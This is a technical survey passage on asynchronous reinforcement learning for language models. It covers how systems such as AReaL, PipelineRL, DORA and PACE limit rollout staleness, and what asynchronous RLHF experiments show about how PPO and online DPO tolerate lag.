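Other systems limit different quantities. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes labeling each rollout with its policy version and the learner step that may use it, and limiting its age to one step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) caps the number of unfinished rollouts. That system alternates generation and training on the same GPUs, and rollouts can continue from one generation phase to the next. A pipeline can therefore produce stale rollouts even if it never generates and trains at the same time.

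The synchronization interval also adds lag. verl's *Recipe* for asynchronous training has one setting for staleness and another for the number of updates between weight transfers. If the learner sends weights only after every fourth update, an actor can start a rollout with weights that are already three updates old.

### AReaL's admission rule

AReaL generates rollouts continuously, without batch boundaries, using four components:

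- **Rollout workers** are the actors, which start a new rollout whenever they have room.
- **The reward service** scores finished rollouts, for instance by running unit tests on code.
- **Trainer workers** make up the learner. They collect scored rollouts from a buffer, oldest first, and update the weights once they have a full training batch. They use each rollout only once.
- **The rollout controller** sends out prompts, passes finished rollouts to the reward service, stores the results in the buffer, and tells the rollout workers when to load new weights.

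If the actors are faster than the learner, the buffer will fill with older and older rollouts. The controller prevents this by submitting a new rollout only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

Here $N_r$ is the number of rollouts submitted so far, including the new one, $B$ is the training batch size, $i$ is the current policy version, and $\eta$ is the staleness limit. The brackets mean rounding down. If the learner uses rollouts in submission order, the left side is the version number of the policy that the new rollout will train.

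With $B = 4$ and $\eta = 1$, the left side can be at most 1 before the first update, when $i$ is 0. The eighth rollout gives 7/4, which rounds down to 1, so the controller submits it. The ninth gives 2 and has to wait. After the first update, $i$ is 1 and the total number of submitted rollouts can rise to 12. Rollouts 1–4 train version 0, which generated them. Rollouts 5–8 can also come from version 0, but they train version 1, so in that case their staleness is 1. With $\eta = 0$, the system is synchronous because the controller allows only four rollouts before the first update.

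The rule limits the amount of outstanding work, but it doesn't strictly limit the age of each rollout. Suppose rollout 1 is extremely slow. The learner can train on rollouts 2–5, then 6–9, then 10–13, and the controller submits four more after each update. Rollout 1 may be many versions old when it arrives, even though the controller never broke the rule. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* about a similar threshold in their experiments.

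A low limit can also slow generation, because unfinished long rollouts count toward the limit. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend a fairly high $\eta$ and used 4 for code and 8 for mathematics.

### Changing the weights in the middle of a rollout

AReaL's actors pause partway through a rollout to load new weights instead of finishing it first, then continue from the same token. In Fu and colleagues' tests, these in-flight updates raised generation throughput by 12–17%.

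PipelineRL, from Piché and colleagues, also updates weights in flight. It runs two loops, and neither waits for a particular rollout to finish. On each pass, an actor sends any finished rollouts to the training queue and adds new prompts until a fixed number of rollouts are in progress. It then loads new weights if the learner has any, and generates the next token of every rollout. On each pass of its own loop, the learner sends out its latest weights, takes a batch from the queue, and makes one update.

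In the earlier example of a 30-minute rollout and an update every 4 minutes, every token had a staleness of 8 because the actor kept version 0 throughout. With in-flight updates, version 0 generates the first four minutes of tokens, version 1 the next four, and so on until version 7 generates the last two minutes. Staleness then falls from 8 for the first tokens to 1 for the last, with an average of about 4.7. Early tokens are staler because the learner keeps updating while the actor generates the rest of the rollout.

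Piché and colleagues also express their rule for the maximum lag, generation time divided by update time, rounded up, in terms of the hardware:

$$g_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{H\,I\,L}{\bar L\,B} \right\rceil$$

where $I$ is the number of generation GPUs, $H$ is the number of rollouts in progress on each, $L$ is the maximum length, and $\bar L$ is the average length. While one GPU writes a rollout of $L$ tokens, all of them together write $HIL$ tokens, or about $HIL/\bar L$ rollouts. The learner makes one update for every $B$ of these. With 44 GPUs, 192 rollouts on each, a maximum length of twice the average and a batch size of 128, the lag can reach 132 updates. A batch size of 2,048 brings it down to about 8.

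Actors still have to pause briefly to load weights. *When Shards Fly* (2026), a paper on weight transfer, describes how both generation and optimization stop while the new weights overwrite the old ones. The generation software determines what happens to unfinished rollouts during this pause. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* documentation lists three options. "Abort" ends the rollouts and returns the partial text, "wait" lets running ones finish first, and "keep" freezes them and resumes with the new weights. vLLM can also label each stretch of tokens with the version that produced it, so the learner can calculate each token's staleness.

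### What happens to the cached attention states

A language model generates each new token using vectors, called keys and values, computed for every earlier token. Recomputing these vectors each time would be very slow, so the actor saves them in a key-value (KV) cache. After an in-flight weight update, the cache still contains vectors computed with the old weights.

After every weight update, AReaL discards the cache and recomputes it by running the whole text so far through the new weights, which takes longer as the text grows. *KV4-RL* (2026) does the same in a system that carries unfinished rollouts over from one update to the next. PipelineRL and Motif 3 keep the old cache, as does the system described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model. *Olmo 3* reports that in-flight updates gave up to four times the throughput of letting every rollout finish before each weight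 transfer, with no loss of accuracy.

Piché and colleagues tested the effect of a stale cache on a 7-billion-parameter model. They saved the weights after every update, then generated text of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next saved version about every 64 tokens. They measured the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, between the resulting token probabilities and those of the newest version. Keeping the old cache gave only a slightly higher divergence than recomputing it, and both gave a lower divergence than generating everything with old weights.

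That result may not hold for longer rollouts or other kinds of model. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training a multi-turn programming agent with a hybrid model, which combines ordinary attention with layers that compress earlier context into a running state. Stale caches from both parts noticeably shifted the next-token probabilities, so the system recomputes all the caches after each weight update. For an agent with long rollouts, repeating the divergence test would be safer than relying on the result from short mathematical answers.

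### Does a mixed-version rollout have a behavior policy?

The importance ratio divides by the probability under the behavior policy, but a mixed rollout is generated by more than one version of the weights. Fu and colleagues argue that it still has a well-defined behavior policy.

Suppose version 5 writes the first 1,000 tokens and version 6 writes the rest. We can define a composite policy that uses version 5 whenever the text has fewer than 1,000 tokens, and version 6 otherwise:

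$$\pi_{\text{behav}}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_5(a \mid s) & \text{if } s \text{ has fewer than 1,000 generated tokens} \\ \pi_6(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The state $s$ includes everything written so far, so it gets longer with each token and never repeats. No state can belong to both segments, so the definition gives each state only one distribution. Sampling a whole rollout from this composite is equivalent to starting with version 5 and switching to version 6 after token 1,000.

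The learner only needs the probability of each token when the actor generated it, so it doesn't have to construct the composite. The system in *Li²SAO* (2026) records these probabilities during generation. This is especially useful with a stale cache, because the probabilities then come from new weights combined with old keys and values, and running the text through either version of the weights alone won't reproduce them.

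*DORA* argues that switching policy versions during a rollout biases the advantage estimate, even if every token ratio is correct. The advantage compares a reward with what the policy would normally achieve. If another version might take over after the next token, the normal result depends on that version too, so an estimate for one version alone is biased. The paper proves that this bias vanishes if each rollout keeps one version, but doesn't measure how large it is in practice. It also acknowledges that switching versions keeps later tokens closer to the current policy.

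The proof from Fu and colleagues justifies token-by-token ratios for mixed rollouts, but it doesn't show that the advantages are correct. It also assumes the switching points are fixed, while in a real run they depend on when the learner finishes an update.

### DORA: several versions at once

DORA generates each rollout with a single model version, without making the learner wait for the slowest rollout. Some groups of machines keep running older versions while others load the newest. For example, when the learner publishes version 2, a long rollout from version 1 continues on machines that still have version 1, while most new prompts go to version 2. The system starts more rollouts than one training batch needs, and the learner begins training as soon as enough have finished.

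DORA limits staleness with a sliding window of at most $K$ versions. The window moves forward only after the system has collected every rollout from the oldest version and passed it on for training. Unlike a cap on the number of outstanding rollouts, this guarantees a limit on staleness, but a very slow rollout can hold back the window. It also means the last token of a long rollout is as stale as the first.

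As rollouts from an old version of the model finish, the machines running that version become less busy. A central scheduler therefore moves the remaining rollouts onto fewer of these machines and loads newer weights onto the rest. Because the destination machine runs the same version, the scheduler can move a rollout's KV cache with it instead of recomputing it. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, reusing the cache reduced the average generation phase from 183 to 166 seconds.

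On 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous system and 1.11 times as many as a system that continued unfinished rollouts under new weights. Most of the gain over the synchronous system therefore came from not waiting for long rollouts, and a smaller part came from generating each rollout with a single version of the weights.

### How lag builds up before and inside the queue

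Rollouts age while the actors generate them and again while they wait for the learner. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, a research post from the company Applied Compute, derive a formula for each part. They count staleness from a rollout's first token and assume that the queue drops its oldest groups when it is full:

$$\text{before the queue} = \frac{C\,M_{\text{tail}}}{B\,\max(1,\rho)}$$

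$$\text{in the queue} = \rho \;\text{ if } \rho < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - 0.5}{\rho} \;\text{ if } \rho > 1$$

$C$ is the number of rollouts in progress across all actors, and $B$ is the number in a training batch. $M_{\text{tail}}$ is the expected length of the longest rollout in a GRPO group, divided by the average length. The ratio $\rho$ is the speed of generation divided by the speed of training, and $q$ is the queue's capacity in batches.

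For example, one run had 120 rollouts in progress, a batch size of 240, a tail ratio of 1.42 and a $\rho$ of 0.63. The formula gives a lag of 0.71 versions before the queue and 0.63 in it, for a total of 1.34. The measured average was 1.26. Across six runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the predictions were within 0.27 versions of the measurements.

In the formula, staleness depends on how much longer the slowest rollout is than the average one, not on the average length. Longer rollouts take more time to generate, but a batch of them also takes more time to produce and train on, so the two effects cancel. Dong and colleagues checked this with selected sets of prompts. Rollouts averaging 11,290 tokens with a tail ratio of 1.29 had a mean staleness of 1.85, while those averaging 6,740 tokens with a ratio of 1.68 had a mean staleness of 2.37.

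When generation outpaces training, a longer queue mostly adds delay. In two otherwise similar runs, reducing the queue from two batches to one lowered staleness from 3.09 to 2.01, and the time per step barely changed, from 141.4 to 142.6 seconds.

Uneven scheduling also adds to lag. In the programming-agent run that *Arctic-SWE* describes, changing how the system assigned rollouts to generation engines cut the average lag from 3.1 to 2.0 updates and nearly halved the time per update.

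### PACE: filtering by effective staleness

Li and colleagues use a similar split to decide which rollouts to discard. Their method, PACE (Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness), measures the average lag over all $T$ tokens of a rollout. If version $v_t$ wrote token $t$, the learner was at version $c$ when the rollout finished, and it uses the rollout at version $j$, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation staleness}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting staleness}}$$

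The 30-minute rollout with in-flight updates finished when the learner was at version 7 and was used to train version 8. Its average lag was 4.7 versions, with 3.7 from generation and 1 from waiting.

The team first ran experiments on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Each run accepted only rollouts within a fixed lag limit and kept the other training settings the same. Over the first 400 steps, higher limits slowed learning, most clearly at a limit of 8. The team also tracked both kinds of staleness in the same setup. As finished rollouts piled up, waiting staleness grew, while generation staleness stayed fairly steady.

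PACE sets its rejection rate based on the size of the backlog. If 150 finished rollouts are waiting and the target backlog is 120, the surplus is 30, so the target rejection rate is 30/150, or 20%. PACE smooths this rate over time so that it doesn't jump whenever the backlog fluctuates.

Rejecting the stalest rollouts is the simplest way to choose the 20%, but it removes too many hard problems, because their rollouts tend to be longer and become staler during generation. In a test with a fixed policy, Li and colleagues found that groups with lower accuracy tended to be staler. Late in the run, filtering by raw staleness also produced higher training rewards than synchronous training, possibly because the remaining problems were easier.

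In simulations, Dong and colleagues found a related bias toward short rollouts. When rollout lengths had a heavy tail, rejecting data more than one version old reduced the average rollout length in the training data from 1,354 tokens to 897. Dropping the oldest groups from a full queue left the average almost unchanged.

PACE tries to avoid this bias by checking how much the policy has changed on the text itself. After a weight update, the actor calculates new probabilities for the tokens it has already written. The prefix forgetting score is the average absolute difference between the new and old log-probabilities. PACE ranks this score against recent rollouts, giving a percentile $p$ between 0 and 1, and turns the percentile into a weight:

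$$F = \frac{p^4}{p^4 + (1-p)^4}, \qquad \text{effective staleness} = \text{waiting} + F \times \text{generation}$$

Two rollouts can have the same raw staleness of 8, made up of a generation staleness of 6 and a waiting staleness of 2, but different effective staleness. If the new policy still assigns the first rollout similar probabilities, placing it at the 25th percentile, its weight is about 0.01 and its effective staleness is 2.1. If the second is at the 75th percentile, its weight is about 0.99 and its effective staleness is 7.9, so PACE will reject it first. Waiting staleness always counts in full because the score doesn't capture changes to the policy after the rollout is finished.

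Li and colleagues compared PACE with synchronous training, unfiltered asynchronous training, and M2PO, a method that masks tokens with extreme importance ratios. They also tested versions of PACE that ranked rollouts by raw staleness or by weighted generation staleness alone. The single-turn runs used Qwen3-8B, and the multi-turn runs used a 4-billion-parameter model that could execute Python code. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at each method's best evaluation in the first 300 steps.

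| Method | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| M2PO | 38.82% | 39.07% |
| PACE, generation staleness only | 36.15% | 44.18% |
| PACE, raw staleness | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| PACE, effective staleness | 41.29% | 47.91% |

In the single-turn runs, PACE recovered the accuracy that unfiltered asynchronous training had lost. Ranking by generation staleness alone did not help, which suggests that waiting time was an important part of the signal. Ranking by raw staleness still worked better than no filtering, so in these runs the bias against hard problems did less harm than an uncontrolled backlog.

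The multi-turn gain of 18.67 points over unfiltered training is harder to interpret because the runs divided their GPUs differently, which affects how lag builds up. The PACE runs used four GPUs for generation and two for training, while the unfiltered run used two for generation and two for training. The PACE variants shared the same allocation, so the comparison between them is more reliable, and effective staleness beat raw staleness by about 2 points in both settings. Choosing the best evaluation on the test benchmarks also makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

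The extra scoring added little time. On six GPUs, a training step took 28.2 seconds with PACE, 26.2 seconds with unfiltered asynchronous training and 97.0 seconds with synchronous training. Li and colleagues report that PACE matched synchronous accuracy in single-turn training while using 47.1% less GPU time. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, PACE again beat unfiltered training on a competition benchmark and remained competitive with synchronous training.

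PACE discards rollouts that the actors have already used compute to generate. Dong and colleagues suggest preventing the surplus instead, by giving generation slightly fewer GPUs than it needs to keep the learner fully busy. In their model, this usually results in less staleness for the same time per update than giving generation too many GPUs, except when generation needs very little compute compared with training.

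## How much staleness did the first asynchronous RLHF experiments tolerate?

In the first experiments on asynchronous RLHF, language models learned about as well from data one update old as from fresh data. At longer lags, PPO learned much less, while online DPO kept most of its performance. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran these experiments for *Asynchronous RLHF*, mainly on a summarization task small enough to repeat at many levels of staleness. As far as they knew, all earlier published work on RLHF was synchronous.

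In an earlier experiment, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) saved the responses that a model generated during training, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them in shuffled order (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*). Slight shuffling made little difference, but heavier shuffling lowered performance. Shuffling only approximates lag, because it also gives the learner some responses from policies further along in training than its own.

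### A summarization task with a stand-in for human judgment

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so that its reward rises while its outputs get worse. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore measured real improvement with a separate 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose preferences they treated as the truth.

The team first fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Reddit posts with summaries. The gold model then relabeled a dataset of paired summaries by choosing the better one in each pair, and the team trained a 410-million-parameter reward model on these labels. This smaller reward model scored the policy's summaries during training and stayed fixed throughout. Each run made 256 updates of 512 summaries, about 131,000 summaries in total, with a limit of 128 tokens per summary.

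The win rate is how often the gold model prefers the policy's summary to the human-written one. It was 25% before reinforcement learning. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) lists the study's on-policy win rates as 86% for PPO, 85% for online DPO and 82% for RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO.

The study also measured how far the policy drifted from its starting point, since a model that drifts too far can lose abilities it had before. The training objective includes a penalty for this:

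$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the policy before reinforcement learning. The team estimated drift from how improbable the trained policy's summaries are under the initial model. A good algorithm reaches a high win rate with little drift.

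### What PPO lost as the lag grew

Noukhovitch and colleagues controlled staleness exactly by making a synchronous pipeline off-policy. The policy generated $N$ minibatches, and the learner made one update on each before the policy generated more. With $N = 1$, all the data is on-policy. For larger $N$, the average staleness is $(N-1)/2$ updates, which is 7.5 at $N = 16$ and 31.5 at $N = 64$. In a run of 256 updates with $N = 64$, the policy generates data only four times.

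PPO reached its highest win rate at $N = 1$ and did nearly as well at $N = 2$. The win rate kept falling as $N$ grew further, a decline the team describes as logarithmic.

But the stale runs also drifted less. When win rate was plotted against drift, the runs for every $N$ from 1 to 64 fell on about the same curve. Stale data slowed PPO's progress along that curve, much as it slowed learning in OpenAI Five, but didn't make the policy drift further for a given win rate. If staleness does no other harm, a pipeline can run with some lag as long as it makes enough extra updates per hour. However, every run stopped after the same number of updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stalest runs would eventually have caught up.

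### Online DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of outputs and needs no advantage estimate. The original method uses a fixed dataset of pairs, while online DPO generates new pairs during training. In the version that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model picks the better output of each pair, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes. Noukhovitch and colleagues used their reward model instead. The policy writes two summaries of a post, the reward model ranks them as $y_+$ (better) and $y_-$ (worse), and the learner minimizes

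$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_- \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ measures how much more the current policy favors the better summary over the worse one than the initial policy did. The learner moves the weights in the direction

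$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)\right]$$

At the start of training, $m$ is 0, so $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. Suppose the policy later becomes ten times as likely as the initial one to write the better summary, and a tenth as likely to write the worse one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then about 0.46 and $\sigma(-m)$ is about 0.39. The policy therefore learns less from a pair as it gets better at separating the two summaries.

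Neither formula contains the behavior policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out that DPO doesn't depend on how the samples were generated, which makes it attractive for off-policy training.

### Why did online DPO hold up better?

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared four methods at increasing values of $N$:

| Method | What it learns from | Effect of more stale data |
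|---|---|---|
| PPO | Rewards compared with a learned value estimate | Best at $N = 1$, then a large loss |
| RLOO | The difference in reward between two summaries | A large loss |
| Best-of-2 | Imitation of the better of two summaries | A large loss |
| Online DPO | The ranking of two summaries | The smallest loss |

At $N = 4$, online DPO reached a higher win rate with less drift than PPO or RLOO. At $N = 64$, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

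The team included Best-of-2, which also picks the better of two summaries, to check whether having that choice explained online DPO's advantage. Best-of-2 lost much more performance on stale data than online DPO did. The team concluded that online DPO's advantage may come from contrasting the two summaries, since it makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

Contrast alone is probably not enough. The study's main text describes RLOO as sampling one summary per post, but the appendix sets the number to two, and the method needs at least two because it compares each reward with the others. With two summaries and on-policy data, RLOO moves the weights in the direction

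$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ - r_-)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)\right]$$

RLOO has the same bracket as online DPO, so it also contrasts the two summaries, but it tolerated stale data poorly. The two methods differ in the factor in front of the bracket. RLOO's factor is the gap in reward between the summaries, which stays the same however much the policy changes after generating them. Online DPO's factor depends on the current policy and shrinks if recent updates have already made the better summary more likely relative to the worse one. This difference could explain why online DPO was more robust to stale data, but the study didn't test that explanation.

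Tang and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation. When they used Best-of-2 to train a model on shuffled data from an online run, the model did about as well as with online training. So imitating the better output can work with data from other versions of the policy, at least in some conditions.

RLOO would have done even worse without a correction. Noukhovitch and colleagues added PPO's importance ratio and clipping because RLOO's gradient ignores the behavior policy, although other researchers had argued that the plain form was already suitable for off-policy data. In a test at $N = 16$, the plain form's performance dropped to zero, while the corrected form kept learning. Online DPO's gradient also ignores the behavior policy, so this omission harms some losses much more than others.

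Lanchantin and colleagues later tested online DPO at longer lags on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They varied the synchronization interval and measured accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems:

| New weights for the actors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| After every update | 58.7% |
| After every 10 updates | 57.2% |
| After every 100 updates | 58.9% |
| Never | 53.7% |

With online DPO on mathematics, an interval of 100 updates did no visible harm, but training only on outputs from the initial model did. On open-ended instructions scored by a reward model, intervals of 5 and 10 worked about as well as 1, while 100 made training too unstable with the settings used. The limit of online DPO's tolerance therefore depends on the task. GRPO was run only on-policy, so the results don't show whether it tolerates more lag than online DPO.

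### Larger policies helped, but larger reward models did not

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the online DPO sweep with policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, keeping the small reward model. The smallest policy ended far from its best result at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$, while the largest stayed fairly close to its best even at $N = 64$.

The study doesn't establish why size helps. A larger pretrained model may need smaller changes to reach a good policy, so old data would stay relevant for longer. It may also get close to its best win rate in fewer updates, so a slowdown would matter less by update 256.

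They then kept the smallest policy and enlarged the reward model over the same range. A larger reward model let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift, but did not make it more robust to stale data. At $N = 64$, the smallest reward model produced the highest win rate. A better reward model scores the summaries more accurately, but they still come from an outdated policy.

### Real asynchronous runs

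The sweep only simulated lag, whereas Noukhovitch and colleagues' real asynchronous runs overlapped generation and training by one step. One GPU generated rollouts while the others trained, so every rollout was exactly one update old. That lag is between the sweep's averages of 0.5 updates at $N = 2$ and 1.5 at $N = 4$, a range that online DPO had already handled well.

On summarization, asynchronous online DPO matched the synchronous version's win rate and drift at all three model sizes. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained 25% faster asynchronously, partly because of asynchrony itself and partly because the asynchronous runs generated text with vLLM, while the synchronous runs used ordinary training software. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM was 12 times as fast.

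Two larger tests made the comparison fairer by using vLLM on a dedicated GPU for both synchronous and asynchronous training. The first trained a general-purpose chatbot from LLaMA 3.1 8B. The team fine-tuned the model on 10,000 human-written demonstrations, trained a reward model on pairs of answers compared by GPT-4o, and then ran online DPO on about 100,000 answers. GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the human-written ones 31.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, and 57.2% of the time after either synchronous or asynchronous training. PPO reached 53.0% with synchronous training and 52.6% with asynchronous training, so it didn't need online DPO's greater tolerance for staleness at a lag of one update.

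The second test trained Rho-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward was 1 for an exactly correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The policy generated four solutions to each problem, and online DPO trained on the best and worst. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 52.2% with synchronous training and to 52.6% with asynchronous training, a difference too small to count as an advantage.

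### Two meanings of "faster"

The study describes the asynchronous chatbot run as 38% faster and the GSM8K run as 68% faster. With the times in its main tables, these percentages come from different calculations:

$$\text{time saved} = \frac{230 - 142}{230} \approx 38\%, \qquad \text{gain in speed} = \frac{218}{129} - 1 \approx 69\%$$

The chatbot figure is the share of time saved, while the GSM8K figure is the increase in speed, with a small difference from rounding. The table below gives both measures for every run and includes a second pair of chatbot times from the appendix.

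| Run | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time | Time saved | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO (main text) | 230 | 142 | 38% | 62% |
| Chatbot, online DPO (appendix) | 213 min | 154 min | 28% | 38% |
| Chatbot, PPO | 507 min | 446 min | 12% | 14% |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 218 min | 129 min | 41% | 69% |

Going by the times in the appendix, the 38% figure is the gain in speed. Those times also fit the step times that Noukhovitch and colleagues report, 54 seconds for a synchronous step and 39 for an asynchronous one, which come to about 210 and 151 minutes over 233 steps. The asynchronous chatbot run was therefore probably about 1.4 times as fast as the synchronous one, not 1.6. The caption for the PPO run also gives 38%, but the times for that run support a gain of only 14%.

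GSM8K gained more because its two phases were almost equally long, at 12.2 seconds for generation and 12.8 for training. Perfect overlap would have cut each step from 25.5 seconds to 12.9, but the asynchronous step took 15.1. The team attributes the overhead to transferring weights and to Python, which lets only one thread execute at a time. It also expects well-optimized synchronous libraries to beat its setup, so these gains are relative to a simple baseline.

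### Using idle GPUs

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried to use the time that the faster side of a one-step overlap spends waiting.

When generation is slower than training, the learner can use its spare time to make two or three updates on each minibatch instead of one. In the experiments, this raised the win rate for the same number of summaries at 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But at all three model sizes, the policy drifted further to reach a given win rate. In the earlier sweep, by contrast, PPO's lag had not changed the relation between win rate and drift.

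With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one, so the generation GPU sat idle half the time. The team used that time to generate four summaries per post instead of two, and trained only on the best and worst. The gap in reward within each pair roughly doubled, and the policy learned so much faster that they halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. The run reached the same win rate as synchronous training 2.5 times as fast. The paper's introduction calls this "250% faster", but it is 150% faster. The policy again drifted further, but the difference shrank as the models grew.

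### Short outputs and a fixed reward model

The real asynchronous runs provide evidence only for a lag of one update. The sweep covered longer lags, but it used small models and nearly the same hyperparameters for every method, so a lower learning rate might have helped PPO at high $N$. Later objectives are designed for much staler data, up to 128 steps off-policy in *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

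The outputs were also short, with limits of 128 tokens for summaries, 512 for math solutions and 1,024 for chatbot answers, which averaged about 290. Every rollout in a batch had the same age regardless of its length, so the experiments didn't test lag concentrated in the longest rollouts, as it is with continuous generation.

The experiments also did not test grader staleness, because the reward model stayed fixed during every run. The design would have handled a new reward model fairly well, though, because in the study's pseudocode the learner scores each batch just before training on it. Even an old summary would get its score from the newest reward model, whereas AReaL would keep the old score.

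## How much lag do reasoning and agent training runs tolerate?

Reasoning and agent models can learn well from data that is a few versions old, but researchers have not found a general limit. In controlled comparisons, a lag of up to three versions usually slowed learning slightly or not at all. At a lag of eight versions, one model learned as well as it did at four, while another collapsed. In one large run, Beam's developers trained the agent model on tokens that were five versions old on average, while developers of other large runs allowed a lag of only one or two.

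### Are stale rollouts worse?

*DORA*, which describes a system that generates each rollout with a single model version, checks training logs for signs that stale rollouts were worse. The logs cover 365,120 rollouts from DORA and two comparison systems, in groups of 16 per problem. In DORA's own groups, 58.9% of fresh rollouts passed, compared with 55.6% of rollouts that were one version old.

The paper attributes this gap to selection. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which tend to be staler. The median stale answer had 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for the median fresh one. When the team sorted the groups by pass rate, the gap nearly vanished within each band:

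| Pass rate of the group | Fresh | One version old | Share of fresh groups | Share of stale groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 10.93% | 11.27% | 20% | 21% |
| 25–50% | 34.42% | 34.39% | 15% | 19% |
| 50–75% | 60.67% | 60.05% | 19% | 20% |
| Above 75% | 86.55% | 86.55% | 46% | 40% |

Fresh groups fell into the easiest band more often, which accounts for the overall gap. The last two columns show this and are calculated from the paper's group counts.

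However, this comparison would probably miss a real drop in quality, because the bands are based on the same 16 answers being assessed. If staleness cut a group's pass rate from 80% to 70%, the group would move from the top band to the one below, and the averages within the bands would hardly change. A second comparison, with 141,632 answers from one of the other systems, showed gaps of at most 0.33 percentage points but has the same weakness. Sorting the problems by how often a separate, fixed model solves them would be better.

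The speed of learning is stronger evidence for the paper's explanation. Between steps 50 and 100, the pass rate on fresh data rose by only 0.113 points per step. At that rate, a policy one version old should be about 0.1 points worse and one three versions old about 0.3 points worse, which is far too little to explain the 3.3-point gap.

The logs also suggest that discarding stale groups would remove useful training signal. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct. Groups with 4 to 11 correct answers out of 16 had a reward variance of about 0.94 to 1.00, while groups with 15 or 16 had a variance of 0.25. The mixed groups were also slightly staler, at about 1.0 versions on average compared with 0.87.

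All of this concerns the quality of the rollouts, not the effect of training on them. A stale answer can be as correct as a fresh one and still produce a worse weight update, because the current policy would have generated it with a different probability. To measure that effect, researchers have to train the same model at several lags and compare the results.

### Comparing training runs at different lags

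The DORA team compared synchronous and asynchronous training of a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Over 100 steps, runs with staleness limits of one and three versions both stayed close to the synchronous run's training reward, although the run with a limit of three learned moderately more slowly. Each step in this setup contains 16 weight updates, so a lag of three versions can mean 48 updates.

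In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested longer lags as part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PipelineRL's in-flight weight updates, and made the learner wait whenever it got a set number of steps ahead of the actors. They call a maximum of 8 steps optimal in the main text, but report in the appendix that 4 and 8 did equally well.

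To compare runs, the team fitted a curve to each one:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. For the study's final recipe, $A$ was 0.61, $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours and $B$ was 1.92. According to this curve, the run had made 79% of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours.

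The curve separates two kinds of harm from stale data. Stale data can slow learning, which raises $C_{\text{mid}}$ or lowers $B$, and an asynchronous pipeline may make up for this with more updates per hour. It can also lower $A$, and more training can't recover that loss. However, $A$ varied by up to 0.015 across three repeats of the final recipe, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise. A lag of 8 could therefore still lower $A$ slightly without the comparison detecting it.

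Khatri and colleagues also compared in-flight updates with the conventional design, which made 8 updates on each large batch. Both designs reached about the same ceiling, but the in-flight design needed less compute to get there, which the team attributes to shorter idle times and fresher data. In an appendix, they say that the choice of design also shifts the ceiling, but the difference in the 16,000-GPU-hour runs was within the 0.02 margin.

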